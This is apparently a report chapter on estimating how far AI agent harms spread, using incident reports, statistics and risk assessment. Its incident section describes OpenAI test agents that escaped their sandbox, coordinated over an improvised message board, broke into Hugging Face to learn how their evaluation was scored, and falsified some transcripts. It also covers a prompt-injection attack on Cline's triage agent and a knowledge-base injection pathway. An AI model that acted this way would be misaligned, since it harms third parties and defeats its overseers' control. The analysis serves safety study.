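The upper limit stays at 1,000 unless the engineer's catch rate is 100%. The company could lower that limit by sending the engineer no more than 20 proposals a day and making the rest wait. No more than 20 bad changes could then get through in a day, even if the engineer approved everything, and the engineer would have more time to read each proposal. The company could also add an automatic check after approval. For example, the build server could block the release of any version that fails a test against an impostor's server, no matter who had approved it.

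## Incident reports

Incident reports describe chains of effects that nobody stopped in time. They cover strangers' accounts, other companies' systems and other things that experiments usually have to simulate. The facts especially useful for testing a proposed bound are the first action, the organisations in the chain, how far investigators found the effects had spread, and how long they took to find this out.

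The most fully documented incident happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. Both companies have published technical accounts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They published a third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

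### From a test at OpenAI to Hugging Face

OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that the agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its public products use to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

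The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared store that could reach the internet. Many of the agents also had tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the store. The chain from there to Hugging Face involved five parties:

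| Party | Part in the chain | Extent found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluation environment | The agents started here and shared what they found | Agents gained administrator control of the package store |
| Hugging Face users | 14 of their credentials were in a public dataset | An agent found the credentials on 10 July and gave them to the others |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | Ran an application that the agents used as a launchpad | Agents controlled the customer's application, but Modal says its own platform was not compromised |
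| An account holder at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1 | A credential for the account was already public | Agents stored data and tools there from 9 to 13 July |
| Hugging Face | Its servers processed datasets that the agents uploaded | Agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories |

The three parties in the middle of the table made no decisions during the attack, but each had left something within reach, perhaps months earlier. A map of the agents' permissions would not have included these parties, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn their access. The invented company is better placed in that it knows who its 200 customers are.

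The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July. Within 13 hours they had administrative access across several of its clusters, groups of machines that run its services. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, including 7,677 on the 11th.

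The known effect on Hugging Face's users was small. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company said agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the tests. It reported no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

The accounts differ on the agents' motive. According to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

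As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents could have cheated successfully without leaving OpenAI's systems, but a false belief about the scoring led them to attack another company, Hugging Face. An assessor who asked what the agents stood to gain from Hugging Face would have found very little, and might have left that route out of the assessment.

### Warnings from May to early July

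The date of the first action depends on where the chain begins. Hugging Face's timeline starts on 9 July, while OpenAI's starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote an unexpected file to the package store.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

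A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and found that the agents were using the store to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use knocked the store offline. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

OpenAI then rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the routes it knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

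Employees had therefore seen the message board, the internet access and the takeover of the store before any agent ran a command at Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know how significant the messages were, and accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The signals look clearer in hindsight than they were, because a report on one incident leaves out the alerts that turned out not to matter. But the repair on 5 and 6 July dealt with the known damage to one service, and the agents' reach depended on everything the service could contact.

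### How later agents built on earlier ones

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

The posts let one agent's discovery serve all the others:

1. On 10 July, an agent found the 14 credentials and posted them.
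2. Early the next morning, an agent obtained a credential for Hugging Face's production systems, which also went on the board.
3. A second agent repeated the first one's method and posted the result. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to work on Hugging Face.
4. That afternoon, another agent ran the first command on a Hugging Face server.
5. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

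Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period quickly joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this combined effect.

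The board also shows a weakness in limits on contact. A rule that let each agent message at most three others would have changed nothing here, because the agents wrote to a shared store that all of them could read. For such a limit to work, OpenAI would have had to count writing to the store as contact with every agent that used it.

Replacing the store did not end the cooperation, and the first message appeared on the new board less than three days later. The research model had been in training while an earlier board existed. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced the model's habit of using improvised channels, which deleting the messages could not undo. In one of the model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but its more serious forms rose sharply.

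On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off access, agents running on a different internal model found files in the store from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control. The store therefore acted as a separate carrier, like the shared memory in the models of spread.

During the clean-up on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

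### Nine days to identify the source

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company knew that an automated system of agents had carried out the attack, but not whose agents they were or which model they used.

During its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but they refused because the log was full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and says the analysis then took hours rather than the usual days.

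On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity linked to the package store. Nothing about the alert suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored at Organization 1 and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Its records also contained the address of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

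OpenAI took about nine days from the first command on Hugging Face's servers to trace the attack to its own agents, and four of those days came after the public announcement. It made the connection because of an alert about later activity in its own systems that was not part of the intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alert would not have occurred. Hugging Face might still have identified the source from the address in its records, but nobody knows how soon.

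Hugging Face could see what the agents did but not who was responsible, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know there was a victim. Reid and colleagues' warning about separate logs applies here.

OpenAI took time to establish even where the research model was running. It reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

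### The extent kept growing

The known extent changed with almost every later publication:

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports access to some internal datasets and credentials, by unknown agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says the agents were its own |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its timeline of about 17,600 actions |
| By 30 July | OpenAI adds four more services that the agents accessed |
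| 26 August | OpenAI reports the 41 workers and four repositories; Wijk and colleagues report the 1,200 agents |
| 25 September | OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties |
| Early October | The number of organisations notified passes 100 |

*Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) is the source for the four services. An estimate of one victim made on 21 July would have been shown to be wrong within ten days.

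The last two rows cover more than the attack on Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI was reviewing everything its agents had done online during training and testing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists the kinds of activity OpenAI found, from bypassing access controls to "agent spam", where agents post material on other people's sites that somebody may have to clean up. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and expected the review to take months.

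There were more than 100 notifications, but OpenAI said that a notice does not imply access to private information or a compromised system, according to El Balad's *وكلاء OpenAI يخرجون عن السيطرة*. El Balad also reports that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, separately used only public data to list 55 organisations whose data OpenAI's agents had accessed between March and September. OpenAI replied that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, including visits to public pages.

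Two separate lists can help to estimate how many cases both have missed. If the lists were independent and counted the same thing, the total would be roughly:

organisations on list 1 × organisations on list 2 / organisations on both

With 100 sites on one list and 55 on the other, an overlap of 50 would give an estimated total of 110, and an overlap of 11 would give 500. Such estimates are unreliable here because the two lists use different definitions, and both searches probably find well-known sites more easily than obscure ones, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Investigators could still learn a good deal from comparing such lists if they first agreed on what counts as an affected organisation.

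### Three shorter cases

In the Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025, the attackers were people and the agent did nothing unusual. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites. To pass on sales enquiries, Drift held tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' records of their own customers. The attackers stole these tokens and, from 8 to at least 18 August, used them to copy data. Google's security researchers said more than 700 organisations might be affected.

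The chain could have continued, because the stolen records included passwords and keys that people had pasted into support messages. Cloudflare, an internet services company, found 104 of its access tokens in the data taken from its account. It replaced them and reported no sign of misuse.

Investigators learned the extent of the theft in stages. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google published its findings on 26 August and described the theft as a problem with the Salesforce connection. Two days later, it warned customers to treat every token connected to Drift as possibly stolen. In September, Salesloft disclosed that the attackers had been in its code repository account between March and June. This disclosure came about six months after the attackers' first known action.

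The second case closely resembles the invented company's harmful ticket. Cline is a coding agent that developers install from npm, and its makers used another agent to sort new issue reports. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, warned them on 1 January 2026 that a stranger could use an issue report to steer the sorting agent, which could expose the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan made the problem public on 9 February. Cline's makers fixed it and replaced credentials, but missed one that still worked.

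On 17 February, somebody used a stolen publishing credential to release an altered version of Cline's command-line package that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' machines. The version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. The download count only roughly indicates how many machines were affected, since automated systems download packages that nobody installs, and a company can download one copy and install it on many machines. The consequences seem to have been mild because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the attacker could have used the same credential to install something much more harmful.

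Anthropic disclosed the third case on 30 July 2026. Three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, and the package ran on 15 outside systems.

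Up to about four months passed between the earliest of these evaluations and disclosure, and the count was still incomplete. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, as Reuters mentioned in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The first step of such a chain is easy to check in a package registry, because the package is public. Finding out where the package ran is harder, because neither Anthropic nor the registry controls those machines.

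### What incident reports can and can't establish

| Incident | First known action | Organisations in the chain | Known extent | Time taken to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Hugging Face | Agents misused a package store, April 2026 | OpenAI, a Modal customer, an account holder at Organization 1, Hugging Face and its users | 41 workers, four private repositories, five customer datasets | Nine days from the intrusion to identify the source; the wider review was still under way in October |
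| Salesloft Drift | Attackers entered a code repository account, March 2025 | Salesloft, Salesforce and their customers | More than 700 organisations possibly affected | About six months |
| Cline | A warning of the weakness came on 1 January 2026; the altered release followed on 17 February | Cline's makers, npm, developers | About 4,000 downloads | About eight hours to withdraw the release; the number of affected machines is uncertain |
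| Anthropic | Misconfigured evaluations, from April 2026 | Anthropic, PyPI, three organisations | 15 systems ran the package | Up to about four months, with a fourth incident disclosed later |

One incident can disprove a bound. If OpenAI had claimed in June that agents in this environment could affect only its own systems, the events of July would have shown the claim was false. A company can also use these cases to find missing arrows on its own map, for example by asking which of its agents share a package store, or which chat assistants hold tokens for its customer records.

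Incident reports can't establish how often agents cause harm, partly because an incident enters the record only if somebody notices it, traces it and publishes it. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public. If both figures are right, at most about a third of the incidents OpenAI knew about were public.

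No court has tested these allegations, and even if all 80 losses of control occurred, they were not necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their systems, which partly supports this reply. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or may not have searched its logs. Comparing developers by their number of published incidents would therefore penalise those that search most thoroughly.

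The logs are incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their data contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The missing activity could account for much more than a tenth of the harm, or none of it. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts also contained commands or results that the agents had falsified. All the falsifications the researchers found were small experiments, but a more skilful one would have been harder to find. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained the ability to alter it.

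The reviewers also had too much text to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The reviewers say these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing.

Separate reconstructions can also disagree on basic facts. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face puts the agents' first root-level command on the Modal customer's application at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table gives 11:34 for the first confirmed access of that kind. The two companies may have applied different standards of proof, but the gap of seven and a half hours affects any estimate of how quickly someone would have had to intervene.

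Most of the evidence also comes from OpenAI, the organisation with the most to lose. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could cover, agreed the list of questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's response. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They write that their report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that, when editing the report, they weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside reviewers.

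Even limited outside review of incidents is far better than none, but without access to the underlying logs, an outsider can't easily tell whether a published list is complete. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents" the company knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

The effects found in an incident are usually smaller than those that were possible. At Hugging Face, agents changed a private code repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change. The proposal was closed without any release, and Hugging Face verified that its published software was clean. Inside OpenAI, agents replaced a trusted software image in the package store with their own, and OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the replacement. In both cases, one more ordinary step could have spread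 the effect to other systems. There was a similar near miss in the UK AI Security Institute's runs, when a maintainer considered an agent's malicious code.

Suppose 60 of the invented company's 200 customers report trouble after a harmful release. The company knows that at least 60 are affected, but the upper limit is still 200 until it checks the other 140. If some of those customers kept no logs of what they installed, the company may never be able to lower the limit to the true number.

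## Statistics across many deployments

Incident reports can't show how often deployments go well. Researchers find this out by comparing many organisations that use an agent with many that don't. Such comparisons usually assume that one organisation's choice has no effect on another's results. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls this the assumption of no interference and explains that it usually fails for infectious diseases. A vaccinated person is less likely to infect others, so unvaccinated people benefit too.

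### When the comparison group is affected too

Suppose 20 software firms compete for the same customers. Ten of them adopt a support agent, and each adopter wins five customers from the other ten firms. The adopters end the year ten customers ahead of the rest on average, because they gained five each and the others lost five each. But customers have only moved between firms, so if all 20 had adopted the agent, none would have gained any.

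Harm can disappear from a comparison in the same way. If the ten adopters' agents put faulty code into a library that all 20 firms install, both groups have the same outages, and the comparison shows no effect.

Without interference, each firm has two possible outcomes, one with the agent and one without. With interference, its outcome may also depend on which other firms adopt. Each of the 20 firms either adopts or doesn't, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns of adoption, and a firm's outcome could be different under each one. Researchers see only one pattern at a time, so they have to assume that most differences between patterns don't affect a firm's outcome.

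*Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (2017) uses two such assumptions to study households. Partial interference means that people affect only others in their own group. Stratified interference means that the number of treated people in the group matters, but not which people they are. For the 20 firms, these assumptions would help a great deal:

| Assumption | Patterns that could matter to one firm |
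|---|---|
| Any firm can affect any other | 1,048,576 |
| Firms affect only others in their group of five | 2⁵ = 32 |
| Same groups, and only the number of other adopters matters | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| No interference | 2 |

### Randomising in two stages

If partial interference holds, researchers can measure effects on non-adopters by randomising twice. They first choose at random what share of each group to treat, then choose at random which members to treat.

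Suppose there are 40 separate markets with 20 firms each. In 20 of the markets, ten randomly chosen firms get an agent. In the other 20 markets, nobody does. The average number of outages per firm over the next year is:

| Market | Firms with the agent | Firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| Half the firms have the agent | 7 | 5 |
| No firm has the agent | | 3 |

*Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* sets out four effects that this design can measure. Here "direct" means the effect on the adopter itself and "indirect" means the effect on others in its group:

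- **Direct:** 7 − 5 = 2
- **Indirect:** 5 − 3 = 2
- **Total:** 7 − 3 = 4
- **Overall:** the average in a mixed market is 6, and 6 − 3 = 3

An ordinary trial inside one mixed market would measure only the direct effect. Its organisers might conclude that ten agents caused 10 × 2 = 20 extra outages, when the true number was 20 × 3 = 60.

Researchers in Honduras used this design to test a health programme for mothers and children. According to *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, they randomly assigned each village a share of households to treat, then picked the households. They assumed that villages did not affect one another. That assumption is much more plausible for villages than for software firms, which can use the same software library as firms on another continent.

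*Identification of treatment response with social interactions* (Manski, 2010) shows that if some members of a population are "leaders" who can affect everyone's outcomes, researchers generally learn nothing from random assignment about the effects they want to know. The maintainer of a popular library could be such a leader. A single choice by the maintainer could reach all 40 markets, leaving no unaffected market for comparison.

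The trial's results also apply only to the levels of adoption tested. Results from markets where half the firms have the agent don't show how many outages would occur if every firm had it.

### Worst-case bounds

Researchers who can't run a trial can still bound an average effect with a method Charles Manski introduced in 1989. They replace every outcome they didn't observe with its lowest possible value, then with its highest.

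Suppose 80 of the invented company's 200 customers use agents of their own. Last year, 20 of those 80 had a serious outage, as did 12 of the other 120. The rates are 25% and 10%, a difference of 15 percentage points, but the adopters may have differed from the others from the start. If each customer's outcome depends only on its own choice, the limits are:

| | Fewest possible outages | Most possible outages |
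|---|---|---|
| All 200 use agents | 20 (10%) | 20 + 120 = 140 (70%) |
| None use agents | 12 (6%) | 12 + 80 = 92 (46%) |

The effect of moving from no agents to agents everywhere is therefore between 10 − 46 = −36 points and 70 − 6 = +64 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so the data alone can't show whether agents cause or prevent outages.

Still, this is a real bound on the average effect for these 200 customers. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) describes such bounds as particularly robust, because they hold even if adopters differ from non-adopters in ways nobody recorded. But they need a highest possible outcome, which financial losses may not have unless something such as a contract caps them.

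Further assumptions narrow the range:

| Assumption | Range of the effect, in points |
|---|---|
| None beyond no interference | −36 to +64 |
| A random discount changes outages only by changing who adopts | −13 to +47 |
| Agents never prevent an outage | 0 to +64 |
| Agents never prevent an outage, and adopters were at least as prone to outages as the others | 0 to +15 |

The second row needs extra data. Suppose an agent supplier had offered a discount to 100 randomly chosen customers, and 60 of them adopted agents, compared with 20 of the other 100. If the outage rates are the same as before, the rate if every customer used agents is between 15% and 55% based on the discounted group, and between 5% and 85% based on the other group. Both ranges must contain the same true rate, so it lies between 15% and 55%, where they overlap. The same calculation gives a range of 8% to 28% for the rate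 without agents. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that if two such ranges don't overlap, the assumption behind them is wrong.

The last row gives by far the narrowest range, but its second assumption is hard to check. If the early adopters were large firms with unusually good engineers, they would have had fewer outages than the others even without agents, and the true effect could be well above 15 points.

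All of these ranges assume no interference between customers. If any customer can affect any other, the range becomes −100 to +100, because last year's data contain no information about a world in which all 200 use agents. Even the 80 adopters had 120 non-adopters around them.

One way to learn something about the effect is to assume that an extra adopter never reduces anybody's outages. Last year's 32 outages, or 16%, are then a minimum for a world with agents everywhere and a maximum for a world without them. The effect must be between 0 and +100 points, so we know its direction but almost nothing about its size. The journal version of the paper, Manski (2013), studies assumptions of this kind. *Treatment response with social interactions* (Lazzati, 2015) shows how to derive them from economic theory about how people respond to one another.

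### Much more code, few more releases

Effects can also shrink as they pass from one stage of work to the next. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. The researchers used Microsoft's internal records and traces in public repositories, such as a settings file that Claude Code reads, to identify which developers had adopted AI coding tools.

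They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison group, since many may have used AI privately. They then compared how each pair's activity had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | Combined |
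|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Proposals to merge changes | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | about +30% |

The last column adds effects from different groups of developers, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 while others adopted agents in 2025. The figure for releases also leaves out agents working alone, because the data were not enough to isolate their contribution. Without those agents, the rise in commits would be about 140%, still far more than the 30% for releases.

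Some of the rise may reflect developers adopting a tool just as they start a busy period. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect and the other raised commits by 23%, so the timing of adoption probably explains only a small part of the result. The estimates for releases are less certain because they include only developers who had published a release shortly before adoption. The effect on releases was close to zero for two of the three products with separate results.

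Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human work at the later stages, such as review. In their model, if one stage's output grows by a factor of A and human work at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

For autocomplete, A is 3.28 at the first stage, and the next stage grows by a factor of about 1.55. An infinite A would raise that factor only to 1.59. After the five stages between lines of code and releases, unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%.

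The calculation bounds how much extra code can increase releases only if the later stages stay the same. Agents working alongside developers helped with those stages too, and raised releases by 20%. A bound that relies on a human bottleneck no longer holds once that bottleneck is automated.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level, as did downloads of new Android apps. Downloads of new Chrome extensions fell, though they had already been falling. The new apps may have been worse, or people may not have had the attention to spare for them. It isn't possible to tell which from the data, which cover barely a year of agent use.

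These findings are only mildly reassuring about harm. 200 customers install each new version of the invented company's library automatically, so its reach doesn't depend on attracting attention. And if the engineer receives 65% more proposals with the same hours to review them, each proposal gets about 39% less time.

### Failures that many deployments share

Suppose ten companies each run a system that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If every failure has the same cause, such as a flaw in a model that all ten use, it is 1%:

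| Cause of failures | Average number failing per day | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.1 | 9.6% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| A shared cause on 0.1% of days, otherwise independent | 0.1 | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| All from one shared cause | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |

Testing each system separately would give the same 1% failure rate in all three cases. The middle row is particularly worrying because a shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each system's failures, yet makes a joint failure 10¹⁷ times as likely as in the first row. The shared cause would also be easy to miss, because there is a 69% chance that a full year of logs from all ten companies would contain no day on which every system failed.

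Companies might hope to avoid this by using models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much this helps, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they compared how often the models chose the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
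|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead two otherwise unrelated models.

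Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used one model for the same job, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Some of those rejected may have been poor candidates. When the simulation limited each firm to one hire, the applicants who were hired got jobs closer to their first choice if all the firms shared a model, because they had more offers to choose from.

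Tieman and Markou (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026) looked for a better guide to models' independence than the developer's name. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to measure how much each pair of models' answers had in common. Texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. They adjusted this measure for how often each character appeared, then tested whether it predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

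The compression measure predicted shared failure, though only moderately. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs it rated most similar and 0.086 among those it rated least similar. Comparing the meaning of the models' answers barely helped predict shared failure, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. A company could use the compression measure to choose a second model, but even the least similar pairs shared more failures than chance would explain. Tieman and Markou tested models answering questions, not agents with tools.

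Shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion. If n systems have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much evidence as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.44 among six leading models that judged the quality of other models' answers. With that much correlation, the six were worth about 1.9 independent judges. Models from different developers had almost the same correlation (0.42) as models from Google's Gemini family (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, so mixing leading and open-weight models may help more than mixing developers.

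Some ways of measuring shared errors exaggerate them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions. It measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models forecast the same events. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had worked independently.

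Human experts also make the same mistakes as one another. A well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson showed this for programmers working separately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with agents running on 23 models. The agents' failures fell into a few recurring kinds of bug. Such shared errors make extra systems less useful, but taking a majority vote among three programs still improved reliability.

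### What one faulty update cost

The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage shows how hard it is to estimate the cost of a shared failure. On 19 July, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, which sells security software, crashed its customers' Windows computers. Gorelick (2024) reported that the outage grounded planes, closed businesses and stopped markets. AI did not cause the failure, but a faulty model update could also reach many organisations at once through a single supplier.

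Five days later, Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct loss to the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. According to Cyber Daily, Parametrix, which provides modelling and other services to insurers, based the estimate on continuous monitoring of more than 6,000 technology businesses. It modelled the cost of interruptions, since few companies could have calculated their own losses by then.

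Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of the total loss, or $0.54–1.08 billion, because many policies make the company pay a large first share of any loss and their limits were low compared with the possible damage. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube also estimated insured losses and expected most of the damage to be uninsured. Two forecasters who agreed about the damage could therefore publish figures that differed by a factor of five to ten, if one reported total losses and the other only insured losses.

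Parametrix's weighted average loss of $44 million per company seems to cover only the companies that the outage affected. If all 500 companies had lost that much, the total would be $22 billion. Parametrix's total is $5.4 billion, which would mean about 123 affected companies. The average also doesn't show how much losses differed between industries. The outage affected every airline in the group, at an average cost of $143 million, but only 5% of manufacturers, at an average of $6 million.

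The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that the $5.4 billion counts lost revenue and extra expenses. The figure leaves out smaller companies, companies in other countries and the passengers who missed their flights, so the worldwide loss was probably larger. But $5.4 billion is not a proven minimum even for the 500, partly because some sales that one company lost may have gone to another, and adding up losses without subtracting rivals' gains ignores this interference.

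Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* warns insurers not to rely on the CrowdStrike outage alone when they model future cloud failures. Companies that depended on physical computers took longer to recover. A fault in an AI model that runs on its developer's servers might reach customers just as quickly, but the developer could also withdraw the model from all of them at once.

The invented company could limit a failure like this by releasing each new version of its library to 10 customers and waiting a day before offering it to the other 190. A version that crashed at startup would then affect at most 10 customers, as long as one of them reported it in time. The version without the identity check would still reach all 200, because it would appear to work normally until an attacker exploited it.

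## Risk assessments and legal limits for organisations

The invented company has to decide whether to keep its support agent before it has any statistics on harmful releases, and it can prove very little about its 200 customers. A risk assessment lets it decide anyway, by having assessors list the ways harm could occur, judge how likely and serious each is, and record their reasons so that others can challenge them. The nuclear and aerospace industries have long used such methods for accidents too rare to yield useful statistics.

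### One pathway, from a document to a leak

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts one of these methods to general-purpose AI. Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but they can't divide a neural network into parts like these, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Assessors therefore trace risk pathways, the chains of causes that lead from a property of the AI system to harm in the world.

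One of their examples is an assistant that looks up documents in a knowledge base before it answers:

| Element of the pathway | In the example |
|---|---|
| Source | The assistant can add outside documents to its knowledge base |
| Hazard near the source | An attacker submits a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The system processes and stores the document |
| Propagation | The assistant recalls the text during a routine query and acts on it |
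| Hazard near the harm | The assistant forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Final harm | People lose their privacy |

Assessors can follow the chain forwards from the source, or start from a harm and work back to what would have to be true for it to happen.

Wisakanto and colleagues don't put numbers on this example, so the following ones are invented. Suppose the company's support agent has a knowledge base like this, and assessors consider the next 12 months. They estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

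| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| An attacker submits such a document | 0.5 |
| The system stores it | 0.4 |
| The agent recalls it and follows the instructions | 0.25 |
| The agent can reach confidential records and send them out | 0.4 |

The chance of the whole pathway is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2%.

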